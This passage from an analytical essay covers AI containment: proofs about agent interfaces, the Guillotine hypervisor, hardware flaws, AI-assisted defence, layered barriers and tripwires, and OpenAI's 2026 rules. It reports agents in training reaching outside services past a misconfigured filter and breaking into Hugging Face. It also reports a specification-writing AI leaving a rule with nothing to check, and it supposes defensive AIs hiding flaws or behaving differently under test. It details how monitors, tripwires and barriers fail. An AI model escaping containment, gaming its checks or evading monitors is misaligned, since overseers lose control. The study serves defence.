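Suppose a company lets an agent buy spare parts from one supplier with a total budget of £100. The interface has a single action, $\text{Pay}(a)$, where $a$ is any whole number. The layer keeps a running total $s$, which starts at 0. If $s + a \le 100$, it sends the payment and adds $a$ to the total. Otherwise it does nothing.

The company wants the total never to exceed 100. Writing $s'$ for the total after a request, the proof obligation is

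$$\forall s \le 100,\ \forall a \in \mathbb{Z}:\quad s' \le 100.$$

If the layer pays, then $s' = s + a$, which the layer has just checked is at most 100. If it refuses, then $s' = s$, which was already at most 100. The total starts at 0, so it stays within the limit after any number of requests. The proof holds for every $a$, however the agent chose it.

But whole numbers can be negative. If the agent asks to pay −£50 and the supplier ignores this meaningless payment, the layer still records a total of −50 and will then allow a payment of £150. The proof is still correct, because $s$ never went above 100, but the company has overspent by £50.

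A better policy would require every payment to be at least £1 and all payments together to total at most £100. The layer described above doesn't satisfy this policy, so a verifier would reject it until somebody added a check that $a \ge 1$. The verifier can find this mistake only after a person has written down what the company wants.

### What Moon and Varshney verified

Their test case was PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework that its developer describes as 100 lines long. They verified the loop that receives the model's requests and carries them out, using an interface with four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

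Moon and Varshney wrote the models and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and used Dafny to translate the verified code into Python. They ran the Python version on a mix of permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events. They believe theirs is the first such proof for an agent framework.

The result is real, but it concerns a small program. The proof covers a model of the loop, and no proof shows that the running Python matches that model in matters such as timing and concurrency. The policy is also modest. It restricts the agent to reading its own folder and calling approved tools, so the agent can still do damage if one of those tools is dangerous.

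### The Guillotine design

Containment verification leaves the hardware to other barriers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts with the hardware and proposes a new kind of hypervisor, a program that runs other software in a closed-off part of a computer and supervises it. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it supervises, which may be able to learn something from traces left in the shared parts. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory. The hypervisor could pause the model, inspect its memory, erase hidden traces or cut its power, while the model would have no electrical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a graphics processor, the model would have to leave a request in a small shared area and wait for the hypervisor to handle it.

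The hardware would also keep the model from changing itself. The hypervisor would lock the model's memory so that the model could not read or overwrite its code or add new code. Mickens and colleagues describe the same protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A processor has to read the weights to compute an answer, so a working design would need to let the fixed program use them while blocking access by anything else the model runs.

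Guillotine would have six levels of isolation. At the lowest, the model would work normally under supervision. Each higher level would take a more drastic step: restricting the model's connections, cutting them, switching off the machine, damaging the cables, and finally destroying the equipment by fire, flooding or other means. Seven administrators would control the level. Three could tighten it, but relaxing it would take five, so a model that had persuaded a few of them could not get itself released. If the hypervisor and the control console lost contact, the machine would switch itself off.

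The paper is a workshop proposal and does not report a working machine. It recommends formally verifying the hypervisor's software. But it places a detector of bad behaviour inside the trusted base without specifying how that detector should work. Even a perfectly verified hypervisor would leave the model running if the detector wrongly classified it as harmless.

Guillotine is for models that have finished training. Locking a model's weights would stop it from rewriting itself in place, but not from helping to write the training code for a successor, because it would do that work through its permitted outputs.

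### Hardware flaws beneath the proof

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in widely used processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program may be able to work out secrets from them. Meltdown let ordinary programs on many machines read memory that belonged to the kernel. Even a kernel whose code was correct could leak data, because the flaw was in the processor.

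Such a flaw doesn't make a proof false, but it means the proof describes an idealised computer rather than the real one. This is why seL4's confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model. The integrity proof doesn't assume that the model includes every channel, and Spectre and Meltdown let programs read data without changing it, although an attacker who reads a password can use it to make changes later. Other hardware faults affect integrity directly. In 2014, researchers showed that a fault in some memory chips, known as Rowhammer, let a program alter data it had no permission to access.

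Separate cores are a good defence against Spectre and Meltdown, because a model can't find traces of the hypervisor in parts that the two don't share. They don't remove every channel. For instance, the hypervisor still answers the model's requests, and its response times might reveal something about what it is doing. Tegmark and Omohundro would also prove the hardware correct, but they list the methods for doing so among the unsolved problems.

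Even a complete proof about hardware would have to assume something about the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The seL4 project accepts that proofs rest on physical assumptions, which it says people have to test by other means. Existing flaws in processors are probably a more urgent worry for a defender than new physics.

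### A specification that omits the harm

The overspending agent shows how a correct proof can protect the wrong thing. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares a specification to a contract, which can include something its writers didn't mean or leave out something they did. Tegmark and Omohundro are more confident, and write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They are right, but that specification doesn't exclude an intruder who talks an employee into giving up a password, because the password is a valid credential. Tegmark and Omohundro also report that the code for preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years, and a lock that opened only for the correct code would have met its specification throughout that time.

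Klein and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to check than a program. Their specification was a third the size of the C code and used simpler concepts. This makes a wrong rule easier to notice, but it helps less with noticing that a rule is missing. Some harms also can't be expressed as this kind of rule, such as a permitted answer that misleads its reader.

Moon and Varshney found a subtler version of the problem when they had AI models write the specifications. One of their example agents could read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety policy had no place for documents, only for files and tools. In some runs, the AI writing the policy could also see the agent's code. It detected the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list then held only because there were no recorded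 calls to check.

The verifier and three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications all accepted this one, and the agent's access to documents went unmonitored. When the AI could not see the agent's code, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, and the rule worked as intended. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can happen. This would catch a rule that never applies, but it would not detect that a needed rule is missing.

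### Effects that bypass the interface

Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't cover an agent that can reach the network without going through the verified loop. It also doesn't cover faults in the layers beneath the framework, which are Python, the operating system and the hardware. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

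They reply by putting the framework inside a sandbox, so that the proof limits what the agent can request and the sandbox limits the damage from anything below the framework. This is sensible, but it leaves the complete system only partly proven, because an agent that gets around the interface faces an ordinary sandbox, with all the usual doubts about whether it will hold.

An event in the proof can also fail to match the effect it is meant to represent. Moon and Varshney's main lemma is that the path of every recorded file begins with the name of the workspace folder. This describes only the text of the path, and whether such a path always leads to a file in that folder depends on how the operating system interprets it. A defender would therefore want the software to put every path into a standard form before checking it.

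The proof also guarantees very little if the interface permits too much. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the agent can do almost anything. Moon and Varshney make this point, and they want framework designers to offer a short list of specific actions. seL4 similarly depends on its configuration. It can keep two programs apart, but not if the person setting up the system lets one write to the other's memory.

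### What a proof costs, and how far AI had cut the price by 2026

Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying another kernel like seL4 with their methods would take six person-years. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code, about 3,400 times as many as seL4. If the effort grew in proportion, a proof for Linux would take roughly 20,000 person-years. It would probably take more, because Linux has many interacting parts, and a change in one can invalidate a proof about another. The usual solution is to leave most of the software unproven and run it on a small, verified kernel that limits the harm it can do. This approach still requires proofs for the drivers of any devices that could bypass the kernel.

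By 2026, AI had made small proofs much easier to produce. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark reported that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing code met its specification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When the AI had to write the code as well, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These failures are less worrying than most AI mistakes because the checker rejects a bad proof, so the defender knows the job isn't finished.

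Moon and Varshney used AI models to write the specifications and proofs for their two example agents. Each of the four runs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which would cost $16 to $34 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Dafny checked each path through the agent's program in 2.5 seconds or less. Comparing this with the person-years spent on seL4 overstates the savings, because PocketFlow is tiny and the proof covers only a few rules, not everything the program does. But a company that wants a verified interface with a handful of actions may now be able to afford one.

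Proofs about kernels were harder to generate. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested two reasoning models on a theorem from the seL4 project. Both identified its source, but neither produced a valid proof after about a minute. One theorem and one minute is a weak test, and newer models with more time might well do better. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, built AutoReal, which uses language models to write seL4 proofs, so researchers were still working on proofs of this scale.

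The work needed to re-verify changed software is especially important when the system improves itself. When the seL4 team added one simple operation, coding it took a day and updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time. A larger set of features took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. If an AI rewrites the software around it every week, people can't keep up, so the AI would have to supply a new proof with each change and the checker would have to block any change without one. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specifications, with AI assistance. If the AI produced a hundred verified components a day, people would then have a hundred specifications a day to read.

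## The view that defenders can stay ahead by using AI themselves

Nobody will soon prove all the software around an AI correct, so most containers will have flaws for some time. Supporters of AI-assisted defence accept this, but they think that defenders, if they use AI themselves, can find and repair the flaws before a contained system exploits them.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how developers of the Firefox browser searched their own code with a preview version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then available to only a handful of organisations, and fixed 271 flaws in one release. Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided developers can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly.

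OpenAI expects something similar inside its own laboratories. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) predicted that models would "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". The company reasons that its safeguards would then grow stronger as its models do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *An Alien Mind*, calling the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it trains and sells such models, though Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

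### The advantages of owning the ground

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the defender and nine that it favours the attacker. He concludes that the subject is too varied to say in general which side AI will help. He is writing about people who attack with AI, but several of the defender's advantages are larger when the intruder is an AI running on the defender's own machines.

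Defenders control the environment that an attacker has to work in. Lohn's examples include network connections, firewalls, access permissions and the choice of software. A defender can also rebuild a container from a clean copy every morning, and normally has the source code, which makes it easier to look for flaws.

Defenders also have an advantage in computing power. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an attacker inside the network risks detection by scanning that much or sending it elsewhere. If the attacker is a contained AI, the defender also controls how much computing power it gets, and could give the defending model a hundred times as much. AI can also read the logs that human teams now throw away because there are too many to look at.

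The defender can slow things down, too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets through barriers, and finds that the chance of a breach is very sensitive to this ratio. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that alarms occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each of $n$ barriers takes the intruder $\tau$ hours. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is

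$$e^{-n\lambda\tau}.$$

If five barriers take an hour each and alarms occur once an hour on average, an intruder has about a 0.7 per cent chance of passing them all without triggering an alarm. If the intruder becomes twice as fast, the chance rises to about 8 per cent. The defender can bring it back to 0.7 per cent by doubling the number of barriers or making each one take twice as long, for instance by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or limiting the speed of file transfers. An outside attacker can't slow the defender down in a comparable way.

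Defenders have these advantages but often fail to use them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency and said at the time that his people got to know a network better than its designers did. They knew which technologies were actually on the network, which could differ from the ones the designers had meant to use. Access to the source code is also less of an advantage over an AI that helped to write the code.

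### What happens when both sides search harder

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer the standard analysis. They write the attacker's expected success $S$ as a function of what the attacker invests, $A$, and what the defender invests, $D$:

$$E[S] = F(A, D).$$

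They then keep the ratio of $A$ to $D$ fixed and ask what happens to the attacker's success as both grow. In their models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, growth favours the attacker when investment is "sufficiently low" and the defender when it is "sufficiently high". They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The pattern depends on levels of investment rather than on dates, though people sometimes shorten it to "attack wins at first and defence wins later". If both sides stop investing halfway, they could stay at the level that suits the attacker best.

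Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the idea with a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall, which makes it far more than twice as valuable. The attacker relies on gaps in the defender's coverage, and beyond some level of spending no gaps are left.

This works only if fully covering a point stops attacks there, so repairs must work. Defenders must also be able to cover every point, which the argument from unknown routes disputes. Defenders cannot find and patch gullibility in a workforce as they can flaws in code. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software attacks covers those flaws, and they leave attacks that deceive people to future research.

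Missile defence shows what happens when the conditions fail. If each interceptor has some chance of missing, and the attacker doubles its missiles while the defender doubles its interceptors, then twice as many missiles get through. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker, unless the defender can deploy enough interceptors to cover the whole sky.

Watching an AI agent's actions may be more like missile defence than like repairing flaws, because a monitor has to catch every new attempt, whereas a repaired flaw stays repaired. If monitors miss one attempt in a hundred, they will miss about ten in a thousand attempts and about a hundred in ten thousand, even if there are ten times as many monitors. So a defender can't assume that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for flaw-finding carries over to monitoring. Monitoring does have one advantage over missile defence, which is that catching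 an agent once can be enough to switch it off, whereas shooting down one missile doesn't stop the next.

### A model with a hundred flaws

A small model makes the effect easier to see. It is only an illustration, and it follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the case where both sides search equally hard. A container has $N$ flaws. The intruder finds each one with probability $x$, and so does the defender, independently. The defender fixes everything it finds. The intruder can use a flaw only if it found it and the defender didn't, which has probability $x(1-x)$, so the expected number of usable flaws is

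$$N \cdot x \cdot (1-x).$$

With a hundred flaws, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |
| 99.99% | about 0.01 | about 1% |

When each side finds few of the flaws, the defender's repairs make little difference. If each finds 1 per cent of 100 flaws, the intruder finds one on average, and the repairs reduce that to 0.99. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. The model's results are consistent with his argument at this level. If each side finds 90 per cent, however, the repairs reduce the intruder's average from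 90 flaws to 9.

The last column of the table is much less reassuring than the middle one. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the intruder has few usable flaws on average, but it still has at least one more often than not. If one flaw is enough to escape, the defender needs results close to those in the bottom row.

An intruder often needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days. If an intruder needs a usable flaw in each of three separate layers, and each layer has a 63 per cent chance of containing one, the chance of getting through all three is about 25 per cent. At the 99.9 per cent level, the chance is less than one in a thousand. This again assumes that the layers are independent.

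The assumption that the two searches are independent is more doubtful. Lohn imagines a defender that finds and blocks a million likely methods of attack, and an attacker that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a very large pool, the attacker needs only one method that the defender missed. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that overlap favours the defender, and they suggest that highly optimised search tools may overlap more in what they find than people do.

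In the model, let $q$ be the chance that the defender has found a flaw, given that the intruder has. The expected number of usable flaws becomes $N \cdot x \cdot (1-q)$. At $x = 0.5$, independent searches leave 25 usable flaws, but if the defender finds nine-tenths of what the intruder finds, only 5 remain. This overlap helps containment, because a developer can have a copy of the AI search for flaws before giving the original access to the container. The developer has to repeat the search for each successor, which may find flaws that the original and its copy both missed.

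### Searching first, and searching new code

In ordinary security, a developer can give defenders a new model months before criminals have anything like it. If the attacker finds each of $N$ flaws with probability $a$ and the defender finds each with probability $d$, the expected number of usable flaws is $N \cdot a \cdot (1-d)$. With 100 flaws, that number is 1 if the defender uses the new model to reach 90 per cent while the attacker is still at 10 per cent. It is 25 when both are at 50 per cent, which is the worst point if they improve at the same pace.

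The defender keeps the advantage only if it keeps improving. Once the attacker also reaches 90 per cent, there are 9 usable flaws again, though if the defender has reached 99 per cent by then, there is only about one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that some capabilities may favour the attacker so strongly that a better model isn't enough. In its example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

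Under the same formula, more usable flaws remain when an AI improves faster than the tools guarding it. If the intruder finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender finds 50 per cent, about 50 usable flaws remain. The table assumes that both sides search equally well, which is generous to a defender facing a self-improving system.

The argument so far depends on there being a fixed number of flaws. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, makes a similar assumption when he calls defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports. The article also quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The Firefox work is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the search for flaws, but not that it finds flaws that only a much more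 capable system would notice.

Holley is right about any one version of a program. But Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that systems rarely stay the same. Developers add features, suppliers change the underlying code, and even security repairs can introduce new flaws. Suppose that a container is updated every week, that each update brings ten new flaws, and that each side independently finds 99 per cent of them. Each update then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses. Over a year, the chance of at least one such flaw is over 99 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe accordingly say that the defence will win in the long run provided that it finds flaws faster than new ones appear.

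A defender who controls the release of new code can keep searching it for flaws before release until several different tools find none. Defenders' control over their own systems helps them most at this stage. Murphy and Stone think leading technology companies may soon have teams of AI agents doing this for all the software they rely on. They describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite, which its developers could then fix before release.

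Most organisations fall far short of this. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. An AI laboratory might therefore fix the vulnerabilities in its own container while the systems outside remain as vulnerable as before.

### Whether anyone can trust the defending AI

Access to the newest model gives a bank a head start over criminals who don't have it yet. But a laboratory trying to contain its newest model has no better model to use, so it has to rely on either an older, weaker one or a copy of the system it is worried about.

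An older model may have a long record of good behaviour, and the laboratory can give it more computing time and full access to the source code. Whether this makes up for its lower ability probably depends on the size of the gap. A copy is as capable as the original, but it may share any bad goals the original has.

The main objection to AI-assisted defence is that it depends on alignment. External security was meant to work even when alignment fails, but if it relies on an aligned AI, a single mistake in training could defeat both defences. Pachocki acknowledges that defence will need "powerful, aligned AI". He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Together, these statements mean that his plan depends on a level of alignment that nobody has yet achieved.

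An aligned defending AI can also fail. Lohn notes that AI models are vulnerable to deception, and that more capable models have historically been harder to secure because there are more ways to deceive them. If an intruder tricks a defending AI that can reconfigure the network, the AI may do more harm than good. Using many copies of one model makes this worse because they are likely to miss the same things, whereas human analysts have different bad habits, so one may notice what another overlooks. A defending AI built by the same methods as the system it watches may also share that system's weaknesses.

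Testing a defensive AI before deployment gives only partial reassurance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A defensive AI could therefore behave well in every test but differently once deployed.

### Narrow tools and independent checks

The usual reply is that a defender can get a lot of work out of an AI without trusting it much, because many security jobs produce results that somebody else can check. If the AI reports a flaw, it can supply a test that triggers the flaw on an isolated machine. If it proposes a repair, the defender can rerun that test along with all the existing ones. If it supplies a proof, a small proof checker can verify it. These checks are likely to catch both lies and honest mistakes.

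Narrow tools reduce the dependence further. A program that feeds random inputs to software and records the crashes has no goals and can't be persuaded to do anything, and the same is true of a program that compares the container's settings with an approved list. A capable AI might write such tools, but people or other programs can then inspect them, and the tools can keep working without the AI.

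Checks of this kind are much better at catching false reports than missing ones, because an AI that finds a flaw and does not report it leaves nothing to check. The defender could plant some known flaws and see whether the AI reports them. An AI that can find every flaw but conceals one in ten at random has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting all of 50 planted ones. But an AI that recognises which flaws were planted will report those and conceal the others. Having a second AI from a different developer search the same code is a better safeguard, although similar training data could give both AIs some of the same blind spots.

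The defender can also limit what a compromised guard could do. For instance, a guard might be able to tighten restrictions but not loosen them, so an intruder who deceived it could interrupt useful work but not get any restrictions lifted. The Guillotine design has a similar asymmetry. But some defensive actions are themselves destructive. Lohn lists ending processes, wiping a computer and temporarily disabling services among the actions that may be unwise to delegate. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts still go to people, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem.

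OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* notes that defensive and offensive work often use the same skills. An AI trained to find flaws for the defender is therefore also well equipped to exploit them, so it needs to be contained too. Containing it is easier if it only reads code and writes reports than if it runs the network.

These measures make AI-assisted defence considerably more plausible, particularly for searching code before anyone uses it. They help less with decisions that have to be made in seconds, because there is no time for a second opinion. They also have to be renewed, because after a year of testing, a guard is a year behind the system it guards, and if people replace it with a newer model, they have to start testing again.

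## The view that security buys time but cannot be the whole defence

A barrier, like an AI guard, needs retesting whenever the system it contains improves. The fourth view is that containment works only for a limited time, but is worth having if developers use that time to build something that lasts longer.

Babcock and colleagues hold this view even though they share much of the pessimism described earlier. They write that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety", and they want to use containers to develop and test systems that learn human values and don't resist correction.

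Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took a similar position in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They studied an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. An Oracle could buy time directly, because researchers could ask it how to build a safer successor. But they would need a way to check its answer without trusting it.

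### Layers and tripwires

In the design that Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2016, the AI sits inside several nested barriers, such as a restricted programming language, a sandbox and a virtual machine. It must break each barrier before it can attack the next one out. Detectors monitor for the first breach so that developers can shut the system down before the AI gets any further. Ideally the detectors sit in the outer layers, where the AI would have more trouble finding or evading them.

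A developer could set a simple tripwire by creating a folder that no legitimate task requires and stopping the run if the agent opens it. Opening the folder does no damage, but it shows that the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The AI must not be able to remove its tripwires or study them closely, even if it can examine the rest of its workings. Bostrom had also suggested tripwires, and the 2017 guidelines warn that they would be useless against a system with full control of its hardware. The container therefore needs internal boundaries that protect the tripwires as well as outer ones that hold the AI in.

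Some escape routes bypass layers of defence. If a researcher opens the AI's output on an office computer, a flaw in the viewing program exposes that computer directly, and the sandbox and virtual machine do not protect it. Babcock and colleagues consider such routes more critical to defend than ordinary ones because fewer layers protect against them.

They also want many independent experts to review a container over a long period, since anyone can design a security system that they themselves can't break. Such a long review is hard to combine with self-improvement. If review takes two years and a new model arrives every few months, several generations will have run in the container before the review ends.

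### Shared faults and repeated attempts

Some invented figures show how much layers help. Suppose a container has three barriers, each of which fails in one attempt out of ten, and the failures are independent. The chance that a single attempt gets through all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that in 2 cases out of 100 a shared fault, such as one stolen administrator password, opens all three barriers at once. The chance becomes

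$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 per cent. That is 21 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault.

Repeated attempts do similar damage. Even without a shared fault, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.70.$$

The table compares some remedies. In the last two rows, each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, and the first alarm prevents further attempts.

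| Container | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one escape in 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.1% | 70% |
| Five independent barriers | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| Three barriers with a shared fault | 2.1% | Almost certain |
| Five barriers with a shared fault | 2.0% | Almost certain |
| Three independent barriers, stopping at the first alarm | 0.1% | 2% |
| Three barriers with a shared fault, stopping at the first alarm | 2.1% | 30% |

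Two extra barriers help a great deal if the barriers fail independently, but hardly at all if they share a fault. A fairly poor alarm helps nearly as much as two extra barriers if somebody acts on it every time. Before adding a fourth barrier, a defender with a limited budget should probably look for shared faults and make sure that alarms stop the run.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. If 1,200 copies of one model all try the same thing, that is closer to one attempt than to 1,200, and the 70 per cent is too high. If the copies share what they learn, later attempts are better, and the figure may be too low. The shared fault could also be a fixed setting, present in only 2 containers out of 100. Repetition then adds nothing in the faulty containers, because the first attempt succeeds, and the overall figure is again about 70 per cent.

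In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot because of a misconfigured network filter. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the company then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route. Its monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of them, so the filter and the monitor had failed on the same cases. Reviews of some alerts had mistaken an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for for a failure to connect. OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough alone.

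### RAND's five security levels

Developers also need to know how strong a barrier is supposed to be. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, offers the best-known scale, which ranks protection by the attacker it should withstand. An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of its owner's safeguards.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
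|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND's early steps are fairly ordinary, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them. Level 5 requires completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use the weights but not copy them out. RAND expected protection against the most capable states to take years of further investment and help from national security agencies.

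No leading laboratory appears to have published evidence that it met either of the top two levels by 2026. The September incident at OpenAI shows that at least one of its training environments was not completely isolated. The company has since moved closer to complete isolation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it posted in November, describes network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet.

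RAND's scale is about theft, so it only partly measures containment. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and outgoing data is physically limited to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take almost four months, which gives the defender a good chance of noticing. But the agent in September needed to send only a few short questions, which would have taken less than a second under the same limit. A laboratory could therefore make self-copying very difficult and still have an escape.

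### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

The stricter rules that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 are a good example of the layered design in practice. OpenAI introduced them after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and for ordinary software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. The second requirement addresses one of the routes that skip layers of defence. The network controls should prevent a single compromised job or supporting service from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them.

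OpenAI's monitoring uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls the pause a requirement, which is a little firmer than OpenAI's own wording.

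Up to an hour can therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. That delay might be acceptable if the agent still has two barriers to break, but not if it has already reached somebody else's computer. The permitted delay should depend on how many barriers remain.

OpenAI puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, although this varies widely between jobs. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If 1,000 processors are running agents, the monitor needs about 200 more. Every agent the company adds increases the compute needed for monitoring, so there will always be some temptation to monitor less.

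The rule applies whenever a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For Astra, OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use.

In September the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff didn't stop it by hand until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

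The company has since built a central stop switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and that a monitor can trigger a stop itself. If Control Room fails, no permission is given and the model stops. This is a real improvement on August, when a model kept running until people decided to stop it, though the decision itself can still take much longer than 35 seconds.

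### Safety cases before training

In late September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to justify a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls it "an aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

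The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a procedure in which someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically.

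A safety case can help show when a barrier should no longer be relied on, because the developer has to write down what the barrier depends on. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. It rested on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first, and the later review cast doubt on the second. OpenAI ended the run permanently and paused other work on its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

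The approved safety case contained a false assumption, so approval had not made the run safe. But once the assumption failed, the company had a clear reason to stop, and it did. The September guidelines make this a rule by requiring developers to have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if a new flaw might invalidate that case.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice, but he doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about arguing from lists at all, which is the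 argument from unknown routes again.

### What to do with the time

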